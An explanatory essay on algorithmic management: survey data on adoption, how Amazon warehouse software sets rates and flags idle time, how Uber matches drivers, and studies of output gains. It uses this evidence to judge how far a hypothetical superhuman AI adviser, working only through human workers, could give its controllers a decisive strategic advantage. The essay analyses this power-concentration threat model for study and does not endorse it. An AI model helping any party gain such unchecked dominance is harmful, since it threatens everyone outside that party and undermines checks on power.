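# Algorithmic management as evidence on machine-directed human labor

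## What is algorithmic management, and what could it tell us about superhuman advice?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, pace, monitor and evaluate work, wholly or partly in place of human managers. The term was first used mainly for digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, but it now also covers many ordinary jobs in finance, transport and warehousing. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines it in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) to include software with and without artificial intelligence, so the term covers both a program that schedules shifts by fixed rules and a system that learns from millions of past deliveries.

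These systems offer some evidence on how much an AI could get done if it were far better than any person at planning but had no robots or machinery and could act only by giving people instructions. Nobody has tested such an AI, but millions of people already spend their working days following individualized instructions from software, and researchers have measured a fair amount of what happens when they do.

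### What the software does

A manager's job has several functions, and software now performs each of them in some workplaces. It assigns work when a ride-hailing app automatically matches a passenger's request to a driver, which the industry calls dispatch. It sequences work when a warehouse worker's handset lists the shelves to visit in order. It paces work with a rate, the number of units an employer expects a worker to handle in an hour. It monitors work when a scanner logs the time of every item, and evaluates it when a delivery platform turns customers' ratings into a score for each courier. It disciplines workers when a low score triggers a warning or locks a courier out of the app.

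Scholars define algorithmic management slightly differently. According to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, many researchers treat "algorithmic control" as a synonym for it, while others use that term only for particular functions such as monitoring. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) add influence over pay to the list of functions.

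Some management software assigns jobs and lets workers decide how to do them. A dispatch system sends a driver to a street corner, for example, but the driver still decides when to change lanes and where to pull in. Other software dictates the job one small action at a time, and the worker does the looking and the physical work. Better job assignment cuts waiting and wasted travel but doesn't make workers more skilled. Step-by-step direction could in principle let a novice perform like an expert, and the more ambitious hopes for machine advice depend heavily on that.

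Direction can also be binding or advisory. Binding direction takes effect without a person's approval, as when a system publishes a schedule or gives a trip to another driver. Advisory direction is a recommendation that a person may change, such as an order quantity suggested to a shop manager. Gig platforms typically use binding direction. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, lists the automatic implementation of decisions among the defining features of management there, along with constant monitoring and assessment, interaction with a system instead of a human, and low transparency.

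The same output can be advice to one person and an order to another. Suppose a program proposes next week's shifts and a manager approves them with a click. The program only advised the manager, but the staff have to turn up because their employer controls their pay and their next shift. Software has no such power of its own, which is easy to forget when people follow it so reliably.

### How common it is

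Estimates run from a tenth of workers to nine firms in ten, mostly because the surveys counted different things.

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It asked about 15 uses of software, listed in the policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* Four instruct workers by allocating schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients and providing task instructions. Seven monitor workers, including their working time, speed, location, fatigue and tone on calls. The last four evaluate workers through targets, rewards, sanctions and leaderboards. The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if its manager reported at least one of the 15. By that measure, 90% of firms in the United States had adopted algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in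 Japan.

That is a loose test, and the OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes merely collecting data about workers. The breakdown by type is more informative. In the European countries, 69% of firms had tools for instructing workers and 67% had tools for monitoring them, but only 35% had tools for evaluating them. The Japanese figures were 25%, 32% and 11%. American firms averaged 90% across all three types, and more than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. In every country, fewer firms had software for penalizing poor work than for rewarding good work.

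The European Commission's Flash Eurobarometer poll, published on 14 October 2026, covered small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of these companies used AI and algorithmic management, and a further 21% planned to. The 42% figure combines AI and algorithmic management, and the most common use, customer service (47%), need not involve managing anyone. Monitoring performance and productivity stood at 36%, and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30%.

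EUbusiness reports the 36% as a share of all the companies interviewed, but The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports it as a share of those that use the tools. The Brussels Times must be right, because only 42% of all companies use the tools at all, so 47% of all companies cannot be using them for customer service. On that reading, about 15% of the companies polled, rather than 36%, use such tools to monitor performance.

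The Eurobarometer's definition covers both tools that decide and tools that only recommend. Recommending appears to be much more common. 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, likewise found that most current applications assist human managers instead of replacing their judgement. These findings cover how much freedom managers had, but not how much their staff had once a manager had made a decision.

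Workers report much less software direction than employers do. In a 2024 survey by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, 19% of employees in the EU said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours (*Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, 2026). EPRS, citing the same survey, puts the share of workers whom algorithmic management affects in some way at 42.3%, ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. The gap between the 69% of firms with an instructing tool and the 18% of employees with software-allocated tasks exists partly because the surveys covered different countries, and partly because a firm can own such a tool and use it in only one department. The employees' answers are the better guide to how many people work under software direction.

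### Why an adviser's need for people matters

A superhuman adviser is a hypothetical AI that plans far better than any person but can only give instructions and relies on people to carry them out. A company or government would presumably control it, and the concern is that its plans might give that company or government a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to prevail over all rivals.

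Power on that scale rests on physical things such as factories, power stations, ships and weapons, and even a brilliant factory design produces nothing until people build the factory. Advice therefore brings an advantage only if a workforce carries it out, and this can fail at several points. The workers must understand the instructions, have the tools and strength to follow them, and be willing to do so. They must act quickly enough that rivals cannot catch up or combine against them. They must also report truthfully what happened, because an adviser that cannot observe the results itself plans the next step from their reports.

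If all of this goes smoothly, confining an AI to advice restrains it very little, because its plans are then nearly as good as its actions. If it goes badly, whoever holds the AI has excellent plans but a fairly ordinary economy. Those who expect it to go smoothly can point out that workers spend much of their time waiting, searching, redoing work and not knowing how to do a task, all of which better instructions might reduce. One estimate puts the possible gain in physical output at tenfold. Sceptics answer that however good the plan is, workers tire and have their own interests, and concrete takes time to set. The size of the gain matters as much as its existence, because a country that doubled its output through better direction might still face a coalition of rivals with more factories.

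### An early picture: "Manna"

In *Manna* (2003), the American writer Marshall Brain imagined software that manages workers. The story opens in a fast-food restaurant in North Carolina, where the "robot" is a PC in a back corner. It is connected to the cash registers, whose data it uses to predict when the bins will fill and the toilets will need cleaning, and to the time clock, which records who is on shift. Customers press buttons around the building to report problems. Each employee wears a headset, through which a synthetic voice gives instructions one small action at a time, such as putting out the warning cone, propping the door open or fetching the mop. The employee does each one, says "OK", and hears the next. When the job is finished, the software may send a colleague to inspect the result.

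This is pure step-by-step direction, and the workers in the story do not mind it at first. The narrator, then a teenager, finds the job easier. His father is appalled and tells him, "You are the eyes and hands for this robot." After three months of adjustment, worker performance has nearly doubled, orders are almost always right and supplies never run out. The chain then removes more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers.

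The doubling is Brain's invention and proves nothing, but the story's explanation for it is useful. The gain in the first restaurant comes from removing idle minutes and forgotten tasks, not from better equipment or unusual strength. That limits the gain, because a crew that doubles its output at the same working speed must previously have been losing half its time. Once no time is being lost, any further gain would have to come from faster movement, better methods or better machines.

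In the second chapter, Brain has later versions of the software set a target time for each task, give a spoken warning of "lagging" to workers who miss it, and dismiss people. The stores then share performance records, so a worker dismissed by one employer can hardly find another job. By this point the software directs about half of American workers, and they obey because refusal means unemployment. The workers in the story receive very good instructions and face a very effective threat, and their later obedience is mostly due to the threat. A superhuman adviser would provide only the instructions, so if a threat were also needed, some human institution would have to supply it.

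Brain also leaves out much that happens in real workplaces. His software rarely makes mistakes about the state of the store. No employee in these chapters knows a better way to clean the restroom or says "OK" without having mopped the floor.

### The inference and its gaps

Existing software gives individualized instructions to very large numbers of people at once. A superhuman adviser would do the same with far better instructions. The existing systems' record on output, disobedience, injury, turnover and error should therefore be some evidence of what the adviser could get people to do.

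How much algorithmic management can tell us about superhuman advice depends on the cause of each result. If a courier loses ten minutes because the software's map omits a locked gate, a better-informed instructor might save those minutes. If a warehouse picker slows down in the ninth hour because her back hurts, a better plan can rearrange the work and perhaps spare her some of the lifting, but her body will still limit what she can do. An average effect of "software direction" would mix the two cases, making it nearly useless for judging what better advice could achieve.

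Existing software differs from a superhuman adviser most obviously in being narrow. It typically pursues a few measurable quantities and cannot respond to objections its designers did not foresee, so its poor results are weak evidence against a far more capable system. But greater capability would not resolve every complaint. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who used the tools reported that they or others could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% reported that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one. A superhuman adviser might explain itself much better than a scheduling program does, but its plans might also rest on reasoning that no manager could check, and the question of who is accountable for mistakes would remain.

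Most of the evidence comes from routine work, and this gap is harder to close. Workers pick items from shelves millions of times a day, so software has plenty of data to learn from and the results are easy to measure, whereas a new kind of power plant is built only once. Eurofound found algorithmic management to be most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage, and comparatively uncommon in construction, agriculture and mining. A government trying to turn advice into physical power quickly would need builders and miners early on, but there is little experience of algorithmic management in those trades.

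The workers researchers observe do the job for pay, and an employer can usually replace them. Both facts make the software look better at directing people than it is. Workers obey partly because they want the wage and fear losing it, and those who cannot stand the system leave and drop out of the figures. An adviser that directed most of a country's workforce could not replace those workers if they quit. On the other hand, soldiers in a war or engineers with a stake in the project might follow good advice more willingly than a warehouse temp follows instructions from a handset.

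That last possibility depends on whose aims the instructions serve. An employer wants more output per hour, while the worker also wants to go home uninjured, so much of what looks like failure to follow instructions may be a sensible response to that difference. Managers seem to know this. Among firms in the OECD survey that had not adopted the tools, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, in every country except the United States. The conflict can sometimes be eased. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. If that holds more widely, the terms on which people receive instructions can change the result even when the software stays the same.

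## How does software direct a warehouse worker or a driver?

Most instructions in a large warehouse start from a delivery promise. When someone in the French city of Metz orders an item from Amazon, the company's system finds the nearest warehouse that stocks it, most likely the one in Augny. The system then calculates backwards from the promise, as Amazon describes it, to work out when the parcel has to leave, and places the order in a queue ranked by priority. It still has to determine who will fetch the item, from which shelf and on which trip.

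### From an order to a pick list

Warehouse software combines orders so that a picker, the worker who collects items from the shelves, doesn't waste hours crossing the building for one order at a time. Bischoff, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Synthesis of Optimization Pipelines for Warehouse Optimization*, divide the planning into four problems. Item assignment determines which shelf each item comes from, since many large warehouses keep the same article in several places. Order batching groups orders that a picker can collect on one tour without overfilling the cart. Picker routing finds a short path past all the shelves on the resulting pick list. Picker scheduling assigns the tours to particular people and sets their sequence.

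Large retailers have to solve these problems quickly and at large scale. *New Heuristics for Large-Scale Joint Order Selection, Allocation, Batching, and Picking* (Grosz and Schnaars, 2026) tested planning programs on a model that researchers at the fashion retailer Zalando devised. The largest simulated warehouse had 100 zones of 10,000 locations each, with around 50,000 orders waiting. The software in such a system makes a new plan every 5 to 60 minutes and has a few minutes at most to compute it. It may also hold an order back in case later orders for nearby shelves can be picked on the same trip.

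Planning routes is worthwhile because pickers spend about half their time travelling. Halving the walking would free a quarter of the shift, enough to pick a third more items at the same hand speed. Eliminating walking would only double a picker's output, so most of a tenfold gain from better instructions would have to come from something other than the route.

Nobody knows a method that reliably finds the best plan for a warehouse of this size in reasonable time, so companies use heuristics, shortcuts that find a good plan quickly. A superhuman planner might find better plans, but better mathematics alone would not make departments share their data. According to Bischoff and colleagues, warehouses often have to solve the four problems separately because different departments are responsible for them or some of the data is missing.

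### The prompt and the scan

In a warehouse where pickers walk to the shelves, a handset can show them the items to collect one at a time. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, small robots carry tall storage towers, called pods, to a station where the picker stands. A light shines on the right item, and the picker takes it out, checks it for damage and puts it in a plastic tote. Once the tote is full, the picker pushes it onto a conveyor belt.

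Next, according to a training manager at Amazon's warehouse in San Marcos, Texas, an employee at the packing station scans the tote so that the system can identify its contents, and then scans each item. The system suggests a box or bag of the right size, and a machine dispenses exactly enough tape to seal it. Farther along the belt, another machine checks that the parcel has the expected weight, and a robotic arm attaches the shipping label. People in this sequence recognize objects, notice damage and handle items of many different shapes, but they do very little of the planning.

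Each scan confirms that the worker has the right item, updates the stock record and lets the system issue the next prompt. It also records the time, which gives the employer a detailed account of each person's shift at almost no extra cost. CNIL, France's data protection regulator, explains in *Employee monitoring* (2024) that Amazon's French warehouses stored the data from every scan and used it to calculate each employee's quality, productivity and periods of inactivity. Supervisors could look up a worker's latest error, the time of each scan and the number of items scanned in the last hour, according to *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the case.

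The scans turn the warehouse into a control loop, which measures a result, compares it with a target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. The loop corrects errors in the work within seconds, for example when the scale flags a parcel that weighs too little, and corrects the worker over hours, days or weeks.

### Rates and idle time

The most detailed public account of that slower part is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on Amazon by the majority staff of the US Senate's labor committee (HELP), which Senator Bernie Sanders then chaired. The staff interviewed 135 people and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, but obtained only 285 documents from the company. The people who came forward were not a random sample, so their accounts are good evidence that a practice exists but weak evidence of how common it is.

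Amazon measures workers' speed by their rate, the number of items they handle per hour, and by "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans. Workers reported expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for putting goods into pods and 450 for picking them out. Workers sealing small packages by machine were expected to seal 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, which comes to 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. Screens at some workstations count the seconds and reset with each item. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less across the whole shift, including time spent stretching, visiting the restroom or waiting for someone to fix a machine.

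A packer near St. Louis had a card that listed the seconds allowed for each step of her job. Packing a box was supposed to take 37 seconds, whether it held one item or thirty. She was expected to pack 80 boxes an hour, which takes a little over 49 minutes at 37 seconds each. That left almost 11 minutes for large orders, breakdowns and everything else.

The system also tracks idle time. Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee that "unknown idle time" accrues when a worker is logged off the workstation software for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. Once this idle time passes an hour in a shift, the company records "time off task". One worker described a manager's screen with a bar for each employee, gray during normal work and blue when the person is off task.

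Software directs the managers too. In at least several warehouses, a program lists the "audits" a low-level manager must complete that day, mostly on the slowest workers. Its instructions include asking whether the worker knows the expected rate, or timing the worker's movements. One audit question is whether the worker reads the screen in less than a second. A manager said her superiors confronted her if she skipped the audits.

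Some workstations also have games in which the player advances by working faster. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not intended to speed people up. But its internal auditing software displayed a claim to managers that workers who used the games became 20% more productive over time than those who did not, along with an instruction to check that the games were switched on. The 20% figure is poor evidence that the games raise productivity, since faster workers may enjoy them more, but it suggests that managers had speed in mind.

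### From a low number to a warning

Amazon compares each worker's weekly speed with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and may discipline the slowest 5%. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although the company says this is very rare. The rule covers entry-level workers who have spent at least five hours on the task that week and 160 hours on eligible tasks in total. Separate procedures deal with mistakes and idle time.

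In one case in the Senate HELP Committee's documents, software measured an employee's idle time and a manager decided how much of it to excuse. The system recorded 48 minutes of unknown idle time on 22 December 2023. When the manager asked why, the employee explained that he had needed the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, counted the other 34 against him, and issued a first written warning, which can lead to a final warning and then to dismissal.

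Amazon rejects the report as selective and outdated. It objects that 135 interviews cover a tiny share of its more than 800,000 frontline employees in the United States. It also says that its expectations reflect what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, and that employees can check their own performance at any time.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon is right that a target that moves with the team's pace isn't a fixed quota, but the worker still has a number to meet. Ranking adds further pressure, because there is always a slowest 5%, however fast everyone works. If the rest of the team speeds up by a tenth, a worker who stays at the old pace falls toward the bottom. In 2020 the rule included a safeguard, singling out only workers in the bottom 5% who were also at or below half the expected rate. The committee could not establish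 whether that threshold still applies.

Amazon has loosened some of its idle-time rules. In 2020, five minutes without a scan was enough for it to start counting time off task. In 2021 Dave Clark, then head of its consumer business, announced that Amazon would average the figure over a longer period, and said the measure's main purpose was to find faulty tools and processes. By 2024 the threshold was the hour described above.

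France's data protection regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023, partly over three indicators. One flagged periods of scanner inactivity lasting ten minutes or more, and another flagged those lasting between one and ten minutes. The third, nicknamed the "stow machine gun", flagged a worker who stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after the one before. Amazon said it would drop the machine-gun indicator and raise the ten-minute threshold to 30. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin of court decisions, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled on 23 December 2025 that the indicators were lawful but that keeping them all for 31 days was not, and cut the fine to €15 million. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the court based its ruling partly on the fact that the machine-gun indicator was meant to detect likely errors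 and did not require anyone to work at a particular speed.

Amazon managers still monitor work rates and time off task and discipline the slowest workers, according to Rosenblum's opinion piece of 27 November, *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (2026). Amazon also has software that recommends moving staff between stations as volumes change, but managers have often overridden it, as Shopifreaks reports in *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026).

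### Matching a driver to a passenger

A ride-hailing platform's main source of information is the driver's phone, which reports where the car is. When a passenger requests a ride, the software estimates how long each nearby driver would take to arrive. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* calls location the most important factor, but the system also accounts for traffic, the type of car and special rules such as airport queues.

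In its early days, Uber immediately gave each passenger the closest free driver. It now waits a few seconds, then matches the requests and drivers in the area as a batch. To see why the delay can help, suppose two passengers request rides at almost the same moment and two drivers are free.

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Driver B | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

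If the software serves rider 1 first, it sends driver A, who is nearest. Driver B must then fetch rider 2, and the two waits total 2 + 12 = 14 minutes. If the software considers both requests together, it sends A to rider 2 and B to rider 1, and the waits total 3 + 4 = 7 minutes, although rider 1 waits four minutes instead of two. Uber's own illustration has a smaller gain, from 11 minutes to 8.

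Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the cost of giving job *j* to worker *i*, here the driving time, and let *x*ᵢⱼ equal 1 if worker *i* gets job *j* and 0 otherwise. The task is to choose the *x* values that

minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

so that each job goes to exactly one worker (Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every *j*) and no worker gets more than one job (Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every *i*).

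Two drivers and two riders can be paired in only two ways, but ten of each can be paired in more than 3.6 million. Standard methods find the exact best answer without trying them all, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of drivers. Basic matching is therefore much easier than planning a warehouse, and it leaves a superhuman adviser less to improve. With the same cars in the same places, even a superhuman adviser couldn't beat 7 minutes in the example above. It could only estimate the driving times more accurately, place the drivers better beforehand or choose a better goal than the shortest total wait.

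To place drivers better, software must account for more than the current batch. Erhun Özkan and Amy Ward developed an algorithm that uses information about demand to allocate drivers across a whole service area. Chicago Booth's *Hiring Is a Headache* reports that some customers may wait slightly longer than they would for the nearest driver.

### Steering drivers with pay and ratings

Once the software has made a match, it offers the trip to the driver, who has a few seconds to accept. If the driver declines or doesn't respond, the software offers the trip to someone else. Uber's Trip Radar feature also lists nearby requests and lets drivers tap the ones they want. Other drivers see the same list, so a tap only expresses interest, as Uber's *What if you had even more trip options to choose from?* explains, and the platform still decides who gets the trip.

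In many countries ride-hailing drivers are legally independent contractors. The platform can change what they earn by starting at six or waiting outside a stadium, but it doesn't tell them to do either. Under surge pricing, the software raises fares in areas where requests outnumber free drivers and shows drivers those areas on a map. In response, some passengers wait or take the bus, and some drivers go to the area or keep working.

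A surge price encourages drivers to move to an area, but each driver has to judge whether the surge will last long enough to justify the trip. Suppose a driver earns $20 an hour where she is and could earn $30 an hour in a surge area ten minutes away. If the surge lasts another half hour, she drives for ten minutes unpaid and earns $10 in the remaining twenty, the same as if she had stayed. If enough other drivers arrive before her, the surge ends early and she earns less than she would have by staying. Drivers can also try to trigger a surge by logging off together.

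Platforms commonly record how many offers each driver accepts, and some reserve perks for drivers who accept most of them. A driver may then take a poor trip to protect her acceptance rate, even though she is free to refuse it.

Platforms use ratings to control how drivers behave during the trip, when no manager is in the car. The passenger gives the driver up to five stars, and the platform averages the recent scores. If a platform averages the last 100 ratings and requires at least 4.65, a driver with an average of 4.80 loses 0.04 points each time a one-star rating replaces a five-star one. Four such replacements bring her to 4.64 and put her account at risk. She therefore has good reason to keep the car clean, stay polite and avoid a detour that the passenger might resent, although nobody has ordered her to.

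The strongest sanction is deactivation, in which the platform suspends or closes a driver's account. Low ratings, safety complaints, suspected fraud or expired documents can lead to it. A deactivated driver can no longer receive trips, so she loses her income from the platform just as if she had been dismissed. Drivers who have other work or a second app can ignore the platform's signals more easily than those who depend on it for rent.

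Parcel delivery drivers have less choice than ride-hailing drivers. According to Rosenblum, Amazon's drivers log in to an app that gives them the day's route and shows which packages to deliver where and in what order, while a camera on the windshield monitors them. Ride-hailing drivers choose when and where to work. Their position is closer to that of someone taking suggestions from a superhuman adviser, except that the platform can back its suggestions with money and access to customers.

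### What the systems can and cannot sense

The warehouse system receives scans, log-ins and parcel weights, and the ride-hailing system receives phone locations, responses to offers and star ratings. These data record events but often not their causes. A 15-minute gap between scans may mean that the conveyor has jammed, that a manager has stopped to talk or that the worker is resting. Clark listed several legitimate reasons for such gaps, and managers have to ask which one applies. The scanners in Amazon's French warehouses also could not fully monitor some tasks, such as moving bins, checking for process errors and training new colleagues.

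Software can partly account for the physical load on a worker, because a warehouse can record each item's weight and shelf height. Amazon says that its software directs workers toward shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. But weight and shelf height don't show how a worker bends or whether her back already hurts. The scanner doesn't measure fatigue either, only a slower pace, which could equally come from a run of awkward items. The OECD's survey found that some employers use separate tools to monitor fatigue, but monitoring alone doesn't relieve it.

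Obstacles are easier to deal with. A routing program that treats every aisle as open will send a picker toward a spilled pallet until someone reports it. Amazon employs "amnesty responders" to find items that have fallen from the pods and might get in the robots' way. A driver's phone location shows that the van has stopped outside an apartment block, but not that the gate is locked and the code on the order is out of date. Cameras could catch some of these problems, and the driver could explain most of them in a sentence. But typing that sentence takes time, and if a packer's average includes every second between scans, even reporting a blocked aisle makes her look slower.

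## How much more do people produce under software direction?

Software direction raises output by an average of zero to about 40%, depending on the study and on what the software changes. The gains come from better matching of people to jobs, better instructions, closer monitoring, and a sense of fair treatment. For example, a warehouse picker might pick more because the system gives her the orders nearest to her, because it shows her a better way to do the work, because she knows it records every pause, or because she no longer suspects the supervisor of saving the easy lists for friends.

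A superhuman adviser would presumably match and instruct people far better than today's software does. Its advantage would be smaller in monitoring, which needs little more than a scanner and a clock, and in fairness, which depends on what workers believe about the system. Employers usually change several of these at once, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. A few researchers have found settings where the effects can be separated.

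### Better matching

American trucking firms in the 1990s bought two kinds of on-board computer. Trip recorders logged speed, stops and hard braking. Dispatchers, who assign trucks to loads, read the log after the driver returned, so they could spot an unauthorized break but couldn't use the log to plan that day's work. More advanced computers logged the same data and also reported the truck's position during the trip and let dispatchers and drivers exchange messages. Dispatchers could then see which truck would soon be free near a waiting load and redirect it.

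The difference between the two devices therefore measures better matching, and the difference between a trip recorder and no computer mostly measures monitoring. *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (Hubbard, 2003) made both comparisons using US Census Bureau surveys of about 36,000 trucks in 1992 and 22,000 in 1997. It measured output in loaded miles, the distance a truck travels with cargo.

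In the raw 1997 data, trucks with advanced computers ran more than twice as many loaded miles a year as trucks with none. Most of that gap had nothing to do with the computers. Firms installed them mainly on newer trucks that worked long routes, and such trucks cover more miles anyway. Hubbard therefore split the total in two:

loaded miles = loaded miles per shift in use × number of shifts in use

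Better dispatch should raise the first term by cutting the time a truck on the road spends empty or waiting. The surveys recorded only the weeks in which a truck worked, so Hubbard estimated the number of shifts by comparing trucks of different ages, assuming that an old truck can cover as many miles in a shift as a new one. After this adjustment, and after accounting for distance, trailer type and kind of fleet, the advantage of the advanced computers shrank to 13%. About 10 points of that came from better matching. Another 2 or so came from functions that trip recorders also have, but this effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

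A 13% gain means about five fewer hours of empty or idle time in a 40-hour week. Only a quarter of trucks had the advanced computers, so the industry as a whole gained 3.3%. The benefits were very uneven. A truck that shuttles between the same two factories every day has little to gain from a better dispatcher. Long-distance trucks that hauled general freight for many different customers made up 16% of the fleet, and a third of them had the advanced computers. That third, 5.5% of all trucks, produced 36% of the industry's gain, probably because their dispatchers had the hardest time matching trucks with loads.

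Hubbard's study was observational, and the surveys did not identify the trucks' owners, so trucks with computers may have done better because well-run firms bought more computers. Hubbard's best evidence against this is that trucks with computers had no measurable advantage in 1992. If the early buyers had been unusually good at finding loads, their trucks should have had an advantage even if the computers were useless.

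Ride-hailing appears to offer a much larger gain. In *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, Cramer and Krueger (2016) compared taxi drivers in five American cities with drivers for UberX, Uber's standard service. They measured the share of working time, or of miles, that drivers spent with a paying passenger. In Boston, taxis carried passengers 32% of the time and UberX cars 46%. In San Francisco, the shares were about 38% and 54%. In Los Angeles, where the taxi data covered only distance, taxis had a passenger for 40.7% of their miles and UberX cars for 64.2%, which is 58% higher. Averaged over the five cities, the share was 38% higher for UberX drivers.

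Software matching is only one of four likely reasons that Cramer and Krueger give. Uber also had more cars than any single taxi company in most cities, so an Uber car was more likely to be near a passenger by chance. Local rules often barred taxis from picking anyone up outside the area that licensed them, so they drove back empty. And Uber's drivers could go home when business was slow and come out when surge pricing raised fares, while taxi drivers typically worked long fixed shifts. Flexible hours may matter less than they seem to, since UberX drivers who worked at least seven hours a day had passengers just as often as the rest.

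The data also have problems, some favoring taxis and others favoring Uber. The taxi figures come from an earlier year, before Uber had taken many of the taxis' customers, which makes the taxis look better. Some UberX drivers were also carrying passengers for the rival company Lyft while Uber's records showed them as empty. In Uber's favor, a taxi driver's lunch break may count as working time, while an Uber driver can switch off the app. Uber supplied the data on its own drivers, and Krueger had earlier co-written a paper that Uber commissioned.

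New York is the most informative city because the gap nearly disappeared there. Taxis had a passenger almost half the time, and UberX drivers did only 3.5% to 5.3% better. Passengers are so dense there that hailing a taxi on the street works almost as well as using an app. Cramer and Krueger cite a simulation of the New York taxi market by Frechette, Lizzeri and Salz, in which telling every driver where the nearest passenger was cut search time by 9.3%. For a taxi that is empty half the time, that would mean roughly 5% to 9% more time with passengers, depending on whether the saving applies to each search or to the whole shift. Matching alone could therefore account for the whole New York gap. Nobody has made the same calculation for Boston or Los Angeles, so the 38% average is best read as an upper limit on what the software contributed.

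Better matching also requires the software to know what makes a match good. In an experiment in Peru, automatic assignment of work lowered output.

### Better instructions

A trial in Yokohama, Japan, came close to testing software that only gives advice. In December 2019 a technology company gave about 500 taxi drivers free use of AI Navi, an app that predicts demand and suggests a route along which an empty taxi is likely to find a passenger. Drivers could leave the app off or ignore its route. They earned a share of their fares, but there was no reward or penalty for using the app. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 62,309 searches by 520 drivers. *Management Science* published the final version in 2026.

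At first glance the app seems to have done harm. Searches lasted 15.6 minutes on average with the app on and 11.7 minutes with it off. But drivers tended to turn it on when passengers were scarce. To correct for this, the researchers compared each driver with himself or herself under similar conditions. In simplified form, they estimated

log(search time) = *α* × (app on) + driver + district + date and hour

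where *α* is approximately the proportional change in search time when the app is on, and the remaining terms absorb differences between drivers, places and times. The app cut search time by 5.1%. A second method gave almost the same answer. It exploited the fact that drivers reached for the app sooner when a passenger's destination had left them in an unfamiliar part of the city.

The less skilled drivers got almost all of the benefit. Kanazawa and colleagues ranked drivers by how quickly they had found passengers in the two months before the trial. The app cut search time by 7.4% for the bottom third and 6.1% for the middle third, and had almost no effect on the top third. The better half of drivers followed 64% of the suggested routes and the other half 62%, so the top drivers apparently gained little because they already knew where to find passengers, not because they ignored the app.

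This is some evidence that instructions can help novices perform more like experts, but the app closed only 14% of the gap between the top and bottom thirds of drivers. Predicting demand is just one part of the skill. A good driver also knows, for example, to stop at the front of the line at a red light, where people on the pavement can see the taxi, and to avoid following another empty taxi.

The effect on output is smaller than the effect on search time, because Yokohama's drivers spent about 58% of their working time searching and the rest carrying passengers. Cutting search time by 5.1% saves about 3 minutes in every 100 worked, enough for about 3% more trips. For the bottom third of drivers, the same calculation gives about 4.5% more trips.

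Drivers had the app on in only 5% of searches, and 319 of the 520 never tried it. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that a saving of about a minute per search may be too small to notice. People would notice if software's suggestions saved them an hour, but they would still need persuading to try the first one.

The trial also couldn't show what would happen if every taxi in the city had the app. Drivers might then race each other to the same corners, so one driver's gain would be another's loss. Total output would rise only to the extent that shorter waits led more people to take taxis.

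### Closer monitoring

There is weak evidence that tracking software makes people work harder, but fairly strong evidence that it makes them more stressed. Managers who install it often expect it to increase effort.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, pooled 73 samples with a total of 17,512 people. They expressed each effect as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation between monitoring and performance of the main task was 0.11. If half of a group of workers are monitored, that means the average monitored worker outperforms about 59% of the unmonitored ones. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. On a broader measure of performance, which also counted learning and helpfulness to colleagues, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation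 between monitoring and stress was 0.19, which means the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 65% of the unmonitored ones.

The stated purpose of the monitoring seemed to matter for performance. Monitoring for safety or record-keeping had a correlation of 0.20 with task performance, compared with 0.08 for monitoring to appraise and reward people. Where the employer gave no reason, performance was slightly lower than without monitoring, though the difference could be due to chance. Stress was higher with monitoring in every case for which data were available.

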